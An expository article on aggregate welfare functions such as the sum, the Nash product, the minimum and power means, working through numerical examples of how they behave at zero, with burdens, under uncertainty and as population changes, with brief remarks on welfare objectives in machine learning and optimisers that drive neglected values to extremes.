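# How aggregate welfare objectives fail at zero, at extreme outcomes and when the population changes

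## What an aggregate welfare objective is and where it is tested

An aggregate welfare objective is a formula that combines the wellbeing of many people into one number, so that a government, a company or a computer program can choose the option with the highest number. The idea comes from welfare economics, which compares outcomes in which some people do better and others do worse. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such formulas. The common ones nearly always favor an option that is better for everybody, and they often give similar answers on everyday trade-offs. They disagree sharply when somebody has nothing, when a loss or gain has no limit, when a choice changes how many people exist, and when some harm seems too grave for any benefit to others to make up for it.

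Much software faces choices of this kind. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) gives the examples of food banks that divide perishable donations among pantries and platforms that ration notifications among groups competing for users' attention. Machine learning programs can also have welfare objectives that nobody intended to write. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) points out that a program that aims to maximize average accuracy already has a welfare objective, in which the benefit is a correct prediction and every user's benefit counts the same.

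Language models are a less clear case. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the signal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes this as learning a reward that adds up users' utilities. That describes the aim of the training better than its result. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), maximising the sum would require that giving more weight to any one source of training data have zero effect on welfare, but at the solution such training reaches, these effects cancel only on average.

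### From many utilities to one number

A utility is a number for how well an outcome goes for one person. A welfare function is any rule that turns a list of everyone's utilities into one number or a ranking. When the list has only one person, every common rule reduces to that person's utility, so the choice between them doesn't matter. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives this as the reason reinforcement learning with one agent has stayed free of the moral questions that come with several.

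*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) sets out the main rules for combining individual utilities. The sum ranks (101, 0) above (50, 50), because 101 is more than 100. The minimum depends only on the utility of whoever is worst off. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The product, or Nash welfare, favours both high totals and equal shares, which is part of why it has defenders. It ranks (4, 4) above (2, 6), 16 to 12, while the sum ranks them equally.

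The rules can favour different outcomes even when no payoff is extreme. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use a small game in which two AI agents receive payoffs of (4, 1) under one agreement, (2, 2) under another, and nothing if they fail to agree. The first agreement has the higher sum and the second has the higher minimum. The product is 4 under either agreement, but a fair coin toss between them raises it to 4.5, because the expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5. If two developers chose different reasonable rules, their agents could fail to reach either agreement.

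### The power mean

Most of these rules belong to a single family, the power mean:

W_p = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of people, u_i is the utility of person i, and p is a parameter that someone has to choose. At p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean, which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does if n is fixed. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the utilities, and as p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the minimum utility. If p is negative and anyone's utility is zero, the formula divides by zero. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, follow the usual convention of setting the mean to 0 in that case.

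The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the family in 1970, and there is a good argument for it. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, list six conditions:

- Raising one person's utility, with the others unchanged, is an improvement.
- It does not matter who has which utility.
- Welfare never jumps when utilities change slightly.
- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same factor leaves the ranking alone.
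- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it.
- Other things equal, a more equal allocation is better.

Any rule that meets all six conditions ranks outcomes the same way as some power mean with p no greater than 1. The minimum itself narrowly fails the first condition, because a gain to anyone but the worst-off person does not change the minimum.

The effect of p is easier to see without the outer exponent. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) notes that maximising a power mean is equivalent to maximising a sum of transformed utilities: u^p when p is positive, −u^p when p is negative, and log u for the geometric mean (p = 0). Under the logarithm, a small gain in utility is weighted by 1/u, so it counts a thousand times as much for a person at 0.1 as for a person at 100. As u approaches zero, log u falls without limit, whereas the square root of u (p = 1/2) falls only to 0. A person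 at zero therefore lowers the total by a finite amount when p is positive, and gains to others can offset this, but no gains can offset it when p is zero or negative.

### Three people

Suppose three people face outcomes A = (10, 10, 10), B = (100, 100, 0) and C = (1, 1, 1). The sums are 30, 200 and 3, so ranking by sum puts B first. The products are 1,000, 0 and 1, and the minimums are 10, 0 and 1, so ranking by either puts B last, below C, where everyone has only 1.

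If the third person in B rises from 0 to x, the product becomes 10,000x. This exceeds C's product of 1 once x is above 0.0001, and A's product of 1,000 once x is above 0.1. B therefore moves from last place to first when the third person gains just over a tenth of a unit, while the other two have 100 each. The table repeats the comparison for other members of the family. A scores 10 and C scores 1 in every row.

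| p | Name | Score of B at x = 0 | B passes C when x exceeds | B passes A when x exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 66.7 | already ahead | already ahead |
| 1/2 | (none in common use) | 44.4 | already ahead | already ahead |
| → 0 | geometric mean | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0 | 0.34 | 3.57 |
| → −∞ | minimum | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The product penalizes x = 0 as heavily as the minimum does, but it penalizes an x just above zero almost as lightly as the sum does. If the third person stays at zero, the ranking changes gradually as p decreases. B loses first place to A when p drops below about 0.18, and falls behind C below about 0.09.

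### Units, zero points and neutral lives

A utility scale has a unit and a zero point, and either may be a convention. Nebel (2023) compares utility with temperature in *The Sum of Well-Being*. Adding the temperatures of two systems at 2 °C to get 4 °C has no useful meaning, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Celsius is an interval scale, which captures how large one difference is relative to another. Mass in grams is on a ratio scale, because an object of zero grams has no mass, so masses can be meaningfully added.

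Aggregate welfare objectives differ in which comparisons between people they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry separates comparisons of level (is Ann at least as well off as Bob?), of unit (is Ann's gain twice Bob's loss?) and of zero (is Ann above or below zero?). The minimum needs only levels. The sum, for a fixed group, needs only units. A power mean with p between 0 and 1 needs all three. The product depends on where each person's zero lies but needs no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant multiplies every option's product by that constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. Endriss reports that, given a few background conditions, the sum is the only rule whose ranking stays the same when each person's zero is shifted separately, and the product is the only one whose ranking stays the same when each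 person's unit is changed separately.

Adding 1 to every utility in the three-person example moves the zero point down by one unit. This leaves the ranking by sum unchanged but alters the ranking by product. The products become 1,331 for A, 10,201 for B and 8 for C, so B moves from last to first although nobody's life has changed. The same problem arises in machine learning because its systems usually record errors, or losses, which someone has to convert into utilities. Cousins (2021) argues in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that there is no clearly neutral way to do this.

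A life is at the neutral level of wellbeing when it is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. This level need not be the zero point of the scale. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) call a life neutral when it is as good as one with no experiences. They give it a utility of zero, and say that this is standard practice and that other choices would work if the rest of the theory changed to match.

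The zero on a survey scale may not be the neutral level of wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies wellbeing, considers where the neutral level falls on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction. If it is 5, extending the lives of the many people worldwide who report less than 5 counts as a harm. If it is 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. *Better than nothing* (Brown, 2023) leaves open whether the neutral level could serve as a true zero, as zero grams does, or is another convention, like setting 0°C at the freezing point of water.

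The philosopher John Broome's term "neutral level for existence" can be confusing. It refers to the level of wellbeing at which adding a life makes a population neither better nor worse, which is more commonly called the critical level. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome sets this level above that of a life that is neutral for the person living it.

### Four boundaries

If anyone is at zero, the product is zero regardless of how everyone else is doing. B scores 0, and it would still score 0 if the two people at 100 dropped to 1. Cousins therefore limits the requirement that a gain to someone raise welfare to lists with no zeros. The product doesn't work at all with negative values, because two people at −10 score 100, the same as two people at 10.

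Unlimited losses and gains are mainly a problem for the sum. It gives (600, 600, −1,000) the same 200 as B, and the total stays the same however far the third person's welfare falls, as long as the others gain as much as that person loses. Expected utility has the same problem when outcomes are uncertain. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and selects the option with the highest total. If utility has no upper limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough value beats any certain but modest good, which philosophers call fanaticism.

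Rules that rank outcomes identically for a fixed population can disagree when the number of people changes. If a fourth person at 4 is added to outcome A, the sum rises from 30 to 34 but the arithmetic mean falls from 10 to 8.5. Similarly, the product quadruples but the geometric mean falls to about 8. The choice of zero point now affects even the ranking by sum. If zero is set five units higher, the fourth person is at −1, and adding them lowers the sum.

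A threshold is a limit that no sum of benefits can override. Someone might hold, for example, that relieving any number of mild headaches could not justify torturing one person. Ordinary addition cannot represent this view, because enough copies of any small benefit eventually outweigh any finite harm. Leximin includes this type of priority, and Endriss notes that no function from lists of utilities to single numbers reproduces the leximin ranking exactly, so a program that maximises one number can at best approximate it.

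### Why an optimiser gets there

A human planner usually compares a handful of proposals that other people drew up, and few people would propose leaving somebody with nothing to give others slightly more. An optimiser searches the full range of options the constraints allow, and the highest-scoring option often lies at an edge of that range.

Goel and colleagues give an example in which three users share two network links, each with a capacity of 1. One user needs the first link, another needs the second, and the third needs equal amounts of both. If the third user gets y on each link, the other two get 1 − y each, and the total is 2 − y. The sum is therefore highest at y = 0, when the third user gets nothing. The product is highest at y = 1/3 and the minimum at y = 1/2. Maximizing the sum excludes the third user even though the data are sound and all three users count equally, because each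 unit that user receives takes a unit from both of the others.

Optimisers also produce extreme outcomes when the formula is a poor stand-in for what people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a toy world in which the state that scores highest on the stand-in is the one people value least. A weak optimiser spreads its probability over many states, but as it gets stronger, all the probability gathers on that worst state. The example is deliberately constructed, so it doesn't show how often real objectives have this shape.

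*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general result. It considers an optimiser whose objective covers only some of the things people value, where improving one thing limits how much the others can improve. If the optimisation converges, everything the objective omits ends at its minimum. If each of those things is one person's wellbeing, anyone whose utility the objective omits ends up at the lowest level the constraints permit.

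## Product and worst-off rules: a person at zero decides the result

Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, originated in a theory of what two people should expect to get from a bargain. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in several ways, but neither can affect the other without consent. He set both utilities to zero at the outcome where they fail to cooperate, which economists now call the disagreement point, and left the unit of each person's utility scale arbitrary.

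Nash then put three conditions on the solution. No available outcome may be better for both people. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. If some options disappear but the solution is still available, it must remain the solution. Only the outcome with the largest product of gains always meets these conditions.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would also be available, and would have a product above 1. So all the options fit inside a symmetrical region where no sum exceeds 2. If that whole region were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). By the third condition, removing the options that aren't actually available doesn't change that choice.

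In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5 better off. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

The product avoids this problem in bargaining because Nash considered only cases in which both people could gain, and either of them can refuse a deal that leaves them below zero. A welfare function for a whole society has neither safeguard.

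### From bargains to societies

In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura adapted the product rule to societies. They replaced the disagreement point with an origin that is among the worst states imaginable for everybody, and measured each person's utility as a gain over it. Ranking options by the product of these gains is the only rule that satisfies their axioms: the ranking must respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike, vary continuously with their utilities, and compare two options using only people's preferences about those options and the origin.

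Changing the origin can change who gets what. Suppose two people are dividing 100 units, and without an agreement one gets 40 and the other gets nothing. If gains are measured from this disagreement point, their product is largest when the person with the better fallback gets 70 and the other gets 30. If gains are measured from a state in which both have nothing, the product is largest when each gets 50. The second version seems to fit ethics better, since a weak fallback is a poor reason to give somebody less.

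*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) derives a measure that, like the product, needs no common unit of utility, but that also needs no special zero. It rescales each person's utility by how much it varies across the efficient options (those where nobody can gain without somebody else losing), then adds up the results and records how far each option falls short of the best. A person at zero has no special power under this measure, but each person's scale depends on which efficient options are available.

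### Dividing things that cannot be split

The best practical evidence for the product comes from dividing indivisible goods, such as the furniture in an inheritance. Eliminating envy is often impossible, since two people may want the same table. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, allows one person to envy another's bundle if removing a single item from that bundle would end the envy. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved that if a bundle is worth the sum of its items, maximising the product always meets this standard and is also Pareto optimal (efficient in the sense above). Maximising the sum or the minimum of utilities doesn't guarantee envy-freeness up to one good.

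Their argument shows why maximizing the product limits envy. Suppose Ann would still envy Ben's bundle no matter which single item is removed from it. Now suppose Ben gives Ann the item in his bundle with the lowest value to him relative to its value to her. Ann's percentage gain more than makes up for Ben's percentage loss, so the product rises, and the original allocation didn't have the largest product.

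Spliddit, a non-profit website that helps people divide things, adopted the product rule in May 2016. A user had asked why its previous method split five equally valued goods among three people as 3, 1 and 1. The obvious alternative is 2, 2 and 1. Both splits have a sum of 5 and a minimum of 1, so the sum and worst-off rules rank them equally. The product rule chooses the second split because its product is 4, compared with 3 for the first.

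Maximising the product does not guarantee everyone their maximin share, which is the most a person could secure by sorting the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then taking the worst bundle. With three people, somebody can end up with only half of that share. But when Caragiannis and colleagues examined 1,281 real divisions on Spliddit, they found that everyone got their full share in more than 95% of them, and nobody ever got less than three-quarters of it.

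*A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) proves that, among rules that add up some function of each person's utility, only the product (the sum of logarithms) guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, extend this to any continuous function of people's utilities that rises whenever somebody gains. They also show that even if a rule only has to prevent envy after the removal of some fixed number of goods, such as a hundred, it must choose the same allocations as the product.

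Their theorem also explains the veto of a person at zero. Any such rule must rank every allocation that leaves somebody at zero below every allocation that leaves nobody there. Raising the zeros to tiny positive amounts can still leave the product as small as one likes, so the original allocation must rank lower still. For goods like these, the veto follows from a fairly mild demand for fairness and is not just an accident of multiplication.

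That conclusion depends on allowing utilities to take any value. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, show that when utilities are whole numbers, several other rules also guarantee envy-freeness up to one good. One of them gives a person with utility u a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u and adds up the scores, so a person at zero adds nothing to the total but has no veto. Suppose Ann values a cup at 1 and a lamp at 3, while Ben values only the lamp, at 1. Maximizing the product gives Ann the cup and Ben the lamp, for utilities of (1, 1). The other rule gives Ann both items, because (4, 0) scores about 2.08 and (1, 1) scores 2. Each allocation leaves one person envious, but removing the lamp would end the envy, so both are envy-free up to one good. When utilities are whole numbers, this fairness standard therefore doesn't settle whether a person at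 zero should have a veto.

### Not knowing who one is

A more philosophical argument comes from geometric rationality, an approach that replaces some of the sums in decision theory with products. The argument starts with someone who must choose for a group without knowing which member they will be. A utilitarian maximises the average of the members' expected utilities, and an egalitarian maximises the lowest. To apply either rule, they must first decide how one person's units of utility compare with another's.

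Suppose that the zero points are fixed, that lotteries between options are allowed, and that some option gives everyone a positive expected utility. Each person's units can then be chosen so that the option with the largest product of expected utilities gives everyone exactly 1. With these units, that option is both utilitarian, because it maximizes the average, and egalitarian, because it maximizes the lowest utility. No option can have an average above 1. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability would raise the average, and because the logarithm rises at the same rate as utility near 1, the lottery would also raise the product above its maximum. The lowest utility can't exceed the average, so no option can raise it above 1 either.

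This result is neat, but it depends mostly on staying neutral about units because we know nothing about them. The units are chosen to make the two rules agree, so someone who has independent grounds for comparing people's gains has little reason to accept them. The argument also assumes that everyone can be above zero, which is false in the hard cases.

Geometric rationality also rejects the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is no better than either of them. In the earlier game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), both outcomes had a product of 4, but a coin toss between them scored 4.5. Defenders see this as a virtue, because a toss can be fairer than picking a winner. But after the toss the group is back at 4 and another toss would again score 4.5, so an agent that recalculated at every step would never stop tossing.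 Defenders answer that the group should stick to the plan it made beforehand, because the person who lost did have a chance of winning, but this works only if the agent can commit to a plan.

### When somebody must end up at zero

If there are more people than goods, somebody gets nothing and every allocation has a product of zero. This can also happen when there are enough goods for everyone to get one. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, give an example with three people and three goods. The first two people want only the first good, and the third person wants only the other two. One of the first two must get nothing they want, so the product is always zero. Giving all three goods to the third person, who has no use for the first, therefore scores the same as any sensible division.

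Caragiannis and colleagues repair the rule by first finding the largest group of people who can all be above zero at once. They then maximise the product within that group and give the others nothing. In the example, one of the two people who want the first good gets it, and the third person gets the other two goods.

The repaired rule keeps both guarantees, envy-freeness up to one good and Pareto optimality. Nobody outside the group can envy a member by more than one good, because that member could then give them a useful item and stay above zero, and the rule would have chosen the larger group. Caragiannis and colleagues consider it highly unlikely in practice that anyone must be left at zero. That is reasonable for Spliddit, where about three people typically share a longer list of goods, but less so for a clinic with ten patients and four doses.

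The first step counts the people above zero, regardless of how much each gets. Suppose Ann values a cup at 1 and a lamp at 100, Ben values only the lamp, at 0.001, and Cara wants neither. Giving Ann both items puts only her above zero, while giving Ben the lamp and Ann the cup puts both of them above zero, so the repaired rule selects (1, 0.001, 0) over (101, 0, 0). If Ben's value for the lamp were exactly zero, Ann would get both items, so an error of 0.001 in measuring his utility can lower hers by 100.

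A defender of the product rule can reply that 0.001 looks small only if Ann and Ben share a unit of welfare, which the rule does not require. On a different scale, the lamp might be worth 1,000 to Ben. This reply is fair when the units are arbitrary, but it doesn't help someone who adopted the product as a compromise between total welfare and equality, because that person thinks the two gains can be compared.

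The repair also doesn't fully specify who goes without. Caragiannis and colleagues allow any largest group, and their guarantees hold whichever one the program picks. Amanatidis and colleagues instead choose, among the largest groups, one with the highest product. If Cara valued the lamp at 50, the first version could still give it to Ben, while the second would give it to Cara.

Under the product rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that for general additive values, the only Pareto optimal rule that prevents this is serial dictatorship, where people take turns to pick whatever they like from what is left. They show that when each person either likes or doesn't like each good, maximising the product selects the same allocations as leximin, and with the right tie-breaking no group of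 people can all gain by lying.

The program breaks ties by favouring people in a fixed order, and it doesn't hand out goods that nobody claims to like. The order must be fixed because otherwise someone could gain by lying. Suppose Ann and Ben both like all three available goods. The largest product comes from giving two goods to one of them and one to the other. If Ann wins the tie, Ben gets one. Now suppose Ben falsely denies liking the third good. The best options are still two for Ann and one for Ben, or the reverse. If the program broke this new tie in Ben's favour, the lie would get him an extra good. With a fixed order that puts Ann first, he gets one good either way. Withholding unclaimed goods stops people from denying that they like a good and then receiving it anyway as a leftover.

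A fixed order favours whoever comes first. Halpern and colleagues show that a suitable lottery over allocations fixes this. Before the draw, nobody envies anyone else's prospects, and still nobody can gain by lying.

### Burdens instead of goods

The product fails differently when utilities are negative. With two people at −10, the product is 100. Making both worse off raises it, and adding a third person at −10 changes it to −1,000.

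Switching from negative utilities to positive costs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are two chores, and each person finds a different one easy (a cost of 1) and the other hard (a cost of 9). The sensible division gives each person the easy one, for a product of 1. A program that maximises the product of costs gives each person the hard one, for a product of 81. A program that minimises the product gives both chores to one person, because the other person's cost of zero makes the product zero, however high the first person's cost is.

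Researchers on fair division therefore treat chores as a separate problem. They adapt the fairness standard for goods so that a person may envy somebody else's workload only if removing one chore from their own list would end the envy. Maximising the product immediately shows that a fair and efficient allocation of goods exists, but whether one exists for chores was a major open question until Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, proved that it always does when costs are additive. The proof combines a fixed-point argument with an algorithm, and the allocation can be found quickly when the number of people is fixed.

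So the fairness standard also applies to burdens, but the product formula doesn't. The main results in favour of the product cover only goods, so they don't by themselves support using it in an objective that has to cover both benefits and harms.

### A small chance of zero

Nash welfare normally takes each person's expected utility first and multiplies afterwards. Someone with a 1% chance of getting nothing is then not at zero. Some people have explored going further and using a geometric mean over chances as well, so that a lottery with outcomes u_i and probabilities p_i has the value

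G = Π u_i^(p_i)

If any outcome with a positive probability has utility zero, G is zero. A lottery that gives a utility of 1,000 with a probability of 99.9999% and 0 otherwise is therefore worse under G than a guaranteed utility of 0.001.

This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. When the worst outcome has utility zero, no such lottery exists, because even a tiny chance of that outcome makes the lottery worthless.

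People who believe that some outcomes must be avoided no matter what may welcome a rule under which a single zero decides the result. Consider a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. The expected value is 1.02 times the present value, so someone who maximises expected value accepts. The geometric mean of the bet is zero, because one of the possible outcomes is zero. Supporters of the geometric mean also point to repeated investments. If a fair coin multiplies someone's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, their expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but over many rounds their actual wealth almost certainly shrinks by about 5% a round, because the geometric mean of the two multipliers is about 0.95.

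Critics reply that the investment argument is about wealth. Money compounds and a bankrupt investor can't place another bet, but this doesn't show that wellbeing works the same way. The geometric mean also needs a natural floor, which wellbeing may not have. Another objection is that expected utility theory defines utility as the quantity whose ordinary average an agent maximises, so the utilities should already reflect any caution about bad outcomes.

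The most practical objection is that almost every action carries some chance of disaster. If disaster has utility zero, all those actions are worth zero and the rule can't rank them. One fix is to replace zero with a tiny positive number and let it shrink toward zero. The rule then ranks actions by their probability of disaster, lowest first, and uses everything else only to break ties. A one-in-a-trillion difference in the risk of disaster therefore outweighs any benefit, however likely.

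### Weights of zero

Geometric utilitarianism, a close relative of geometric rationality, gives each person a weight w_i and maximises Π u_i^(w_i), with weights that add up to 1. If a planner splits $100 between two people who value every dollar equally, this rule divides the money in proportion to their weights, so small changes in weights have small effects. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, which gives the whole $100 to whoever has the larger weight and can switch it to the other person after a tiny change in weights.

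That smoothness breaks down when weights reach zero. Suppose Alice's income is settled separately, and the planner is dividing $100 between Bob and Carol. If Alice has a weight of 0.98 and the others have 0.01 each, Bob and Carol get $50 each. If their weights are 0.019 and 0.001, Bob gets $95 and Carol $5. Only the ratio of Bob's weight to Carol's matters, however small both are. If both weights are zero, every split is equally good, and so is giving them nothing. Whichever split the planner then picks, shrinking the weights to zero in some other ratio would have led to a different one.

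Each person's power jumps more sharply. If Bob's weight is zero, he doesn't count at all, but with any positive weight, even a millionth, he can reduce the whole product to zero by being at zero. One remedy is to take a small fraction of everyone's weight and share it out equally, so that nobody has zero weight. This removes the jump, but it also gives every person a full veto, and somebody still has to decide whom to include.

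### The worst-off person who cannot be helped

Maximising the minimum avoids several of these problems, because it can handle negative utilities and gives no special status to a person at zero. However, the worst-off person decides the result at any level of wellbeing, not only at zero.

Suppose one of three people has an untreatable illness and will be at 2 whatever anyone does. The minimum is 2 whether the other two are at 2 or at 100, so the worst-off rule gives no reason to help them. The product is 8 in the first case and 20,000 in the second, so the product rule does. If the ill person were at 0 instead, the minimum and the product would both be 0 in either case, and neither rule would give a reason to help the other two.

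Maximising the minimum also gives poor results when the worst-off person can be helped only slightly. If a treatment raised the ill person from 2 to 2.01, but providing it reduced the other two from 100 to 2.01, the minimum rule would choose it. The product rule would reject it, because the product would fall from 20,000 to about 8. Above zero, the product compares proportional gains and losses, which limits how much others can lose to help someone who is hard to help. Leximin would at least break the tie in favour of the two healthy people when nothing can be done for the third, but it would still choose this treatment.

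## Total welfare: any loss can be outweighed and every good life counts

On the total view, a population is better when its sum of wellbeing is greater. Unlike the worst-off rule, it rules out the treatment that would barely help the ill person and leave the other two much worse off, because the sum would fall from 202 to about 6. A person at zero adds nothing to the sum but doesn't stop other people's wellbeing from counting. Negative utilities also need no special handling. Two people at −10 total −20, a third at −10 lowers the total to −30, and relieving anyone's suffering raises it.

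### Ignoring people whom a choice leaves alone

The total view is also separable, which means that people whose lives are the same under every option don't affect the ranking, because their wellbeing adds the same amount to each total. This makes the view much easier to apply in practice. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) gives the example of deciding whether schools should invest more in younger or older children. Without separability, the answer could depend on how well off people are in distant countries or were in past centuries.

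Separability is more controversial when a choice changes how many people exist. Suppose a couple could have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 4. On the total view, this adds 4 to the world's welfare, whoever else exists. On the average view, whether the child makes the world better or worse depends on how well off everyone else is. A blog essay, *Utilitarianism wins outright part 8*, describes a case in which we discover large numbers of happy aliens whom we can never affect. It would be strange if this discovery changed which new lives on Earth were good to add.

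Separability alone doesn't imply the total view. A rule that subtracts 5 from each person's wellbeing before summing is also separable, and it would count adding the child with wellbeing 4 as a loss. The total view also requires the assumptions that adding a neutral life makes a population neither better nor worse, and that a unit of wellbeing counts the same at every level.

### Harsanyi's theorem

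The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people and a planner who ranks lotteries over outcomes for them. The theorem assumes that:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The planner also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some quantity.
- If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the planner. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

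It follows that the planner ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the people's utilities, with positive weights.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben get utilities of (2, 0) or (0, 2). Each has an expected utility of 1, so both find the toss as good as a guaranteed (1, 1), and the planner must agree. If the planner is also impartial, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good, and a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them. So (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), and the planner is indifferent to how the total is divided.

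Nash welfare violates the second assumption because it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results, as in the earlier example. Its defenders would therefore reject the assumption.

The economist Amartya Sen raised the different objection that the utilities in the theorem represent people's preferences between lotteries and needn't measure wellbeing. If each person's utility were the square root of their wellbeing, the planner would be adding up square roots, so a gain in wellbeing would count for more if it went to someone who had less. A supporter of the total view therefore has to argue separately that these utilities increase linearly with wellbeing. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, and equal weights require impartiality and a common unit.

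The theorem doesn't cover changes in the number of people. The sum, the average, and the sum after subtracting 5 for each person are all compatible with it, because they rank outcomes differently only when the population changes. One could extend the theorem to everyone who might exist by giving non-existence a utility of zero. With equal weights, this produces the total view, but only because the choice of zero already determines when a new life counts as a gain.

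### The repugnant conclusion

If welfare is added up, enough tiny gains can outweigh any loss. The same arithmetic applied to the number of lives leads to the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of barely good lives would be better. Ten lives at 100 have a total of 1,000, while 100,001 lives at 0.01 have a total of 1,000.01, so the second population is better on the total view. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the conclusion in 1984, started from at least ten billion excellent lives, but the same reasoning applies to any starting number.

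A life at welfare level 0.01 is hard to picture. Petersen says it could be a flat existence of potatoes and muzak, or one whose ecstasies just outweigh its agonies.

In the very repugnant conclusion, the larger population also contains terrible lives. For example, ten lives at −100 and 200,001 lives at 0.01 again total 1,000.01, so by total welfare this population is also better than ten lives at 100. Its best lives are barely worth living, and ten people who need never have existed have lives full of suffering.

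### Arguments for accepting it

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the repugnant conclusion is true, using three imaginary worlds:

| World | Population | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | the same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, because the original million are all better off and the new people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. With enough extra people, each person's wellbeing in Z can be as close to zero as one likes.

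In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) defends a similar series of steps. In the first step, existing people gain and the new people are glad to be alive. In each later step, the worse off gain more than the better off lose.

Critics usually attack the first step. Some doubt that we should count the wellbeing of people who exist in only one of the two worlds. Huemer replies that A+ is better than A either way, since the original million gain. He is right, but someone who counts only people in both worlds can still hold that Z is worse than A, because the original million fall from 100 to 3. This means giving up transitivity, which Huemer thinks we should keep. A person who prefers A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z would pay a little for each swap and end up back at A with less money.

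Huemer also gives reasons to distrust the feeling of repugnance. People may judge a world by asking whether they would like to live in it, which ignores how many others get to live. They are also bad at imagining large numbers. Parfit (2016) answers that we don't have to imagine them, because we can understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones. This shows that the belief is clear, but it doesn't address Huemer's worry that we come to hold it in an unreliable way.

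Many specialists no longer think that a theory has to avoid the repugnant conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues (2021) agree that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the conclusion, and that its other properties matter and may prove decisive. They also agree that we shouldn't doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable.

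The signatories have different reasons for their shared position. Some think readers mistake lives barely worth living for bad lives. Others point out that a population of the required size may never be possible, so theories that differ over the repugnant conclusion could recommend the same policies in every real choice. A few doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning to state the problem. The signatories include Asheim and Zuber, who had developed a welfare function that avoids Parfit's original version of the repugnant conclusion.

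### Whether rival views escape

Spears and Budolfson argue that no plausible view avoids the repugnant conclusion. The usual definition of that conclusion compares two populations with nobody in common, but real choices always leave some people's lives unchanged, if only those of the dead. Spears and Budolfson therefore allow both options to include the same unaffected group.

With this change, the average view has its own repugnant cases. Suppose ten people have welfare −10 whatever happens, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at 0.000001. Adding the ten gives an average of −0.5, while adding the 10,000 gives about −0.01, because so many people near zero pull the average toward zero. The average view therefore prefers adding the 10,000. The total view prefers adding the ten, since that gives a total of −10 rather than −99.99.

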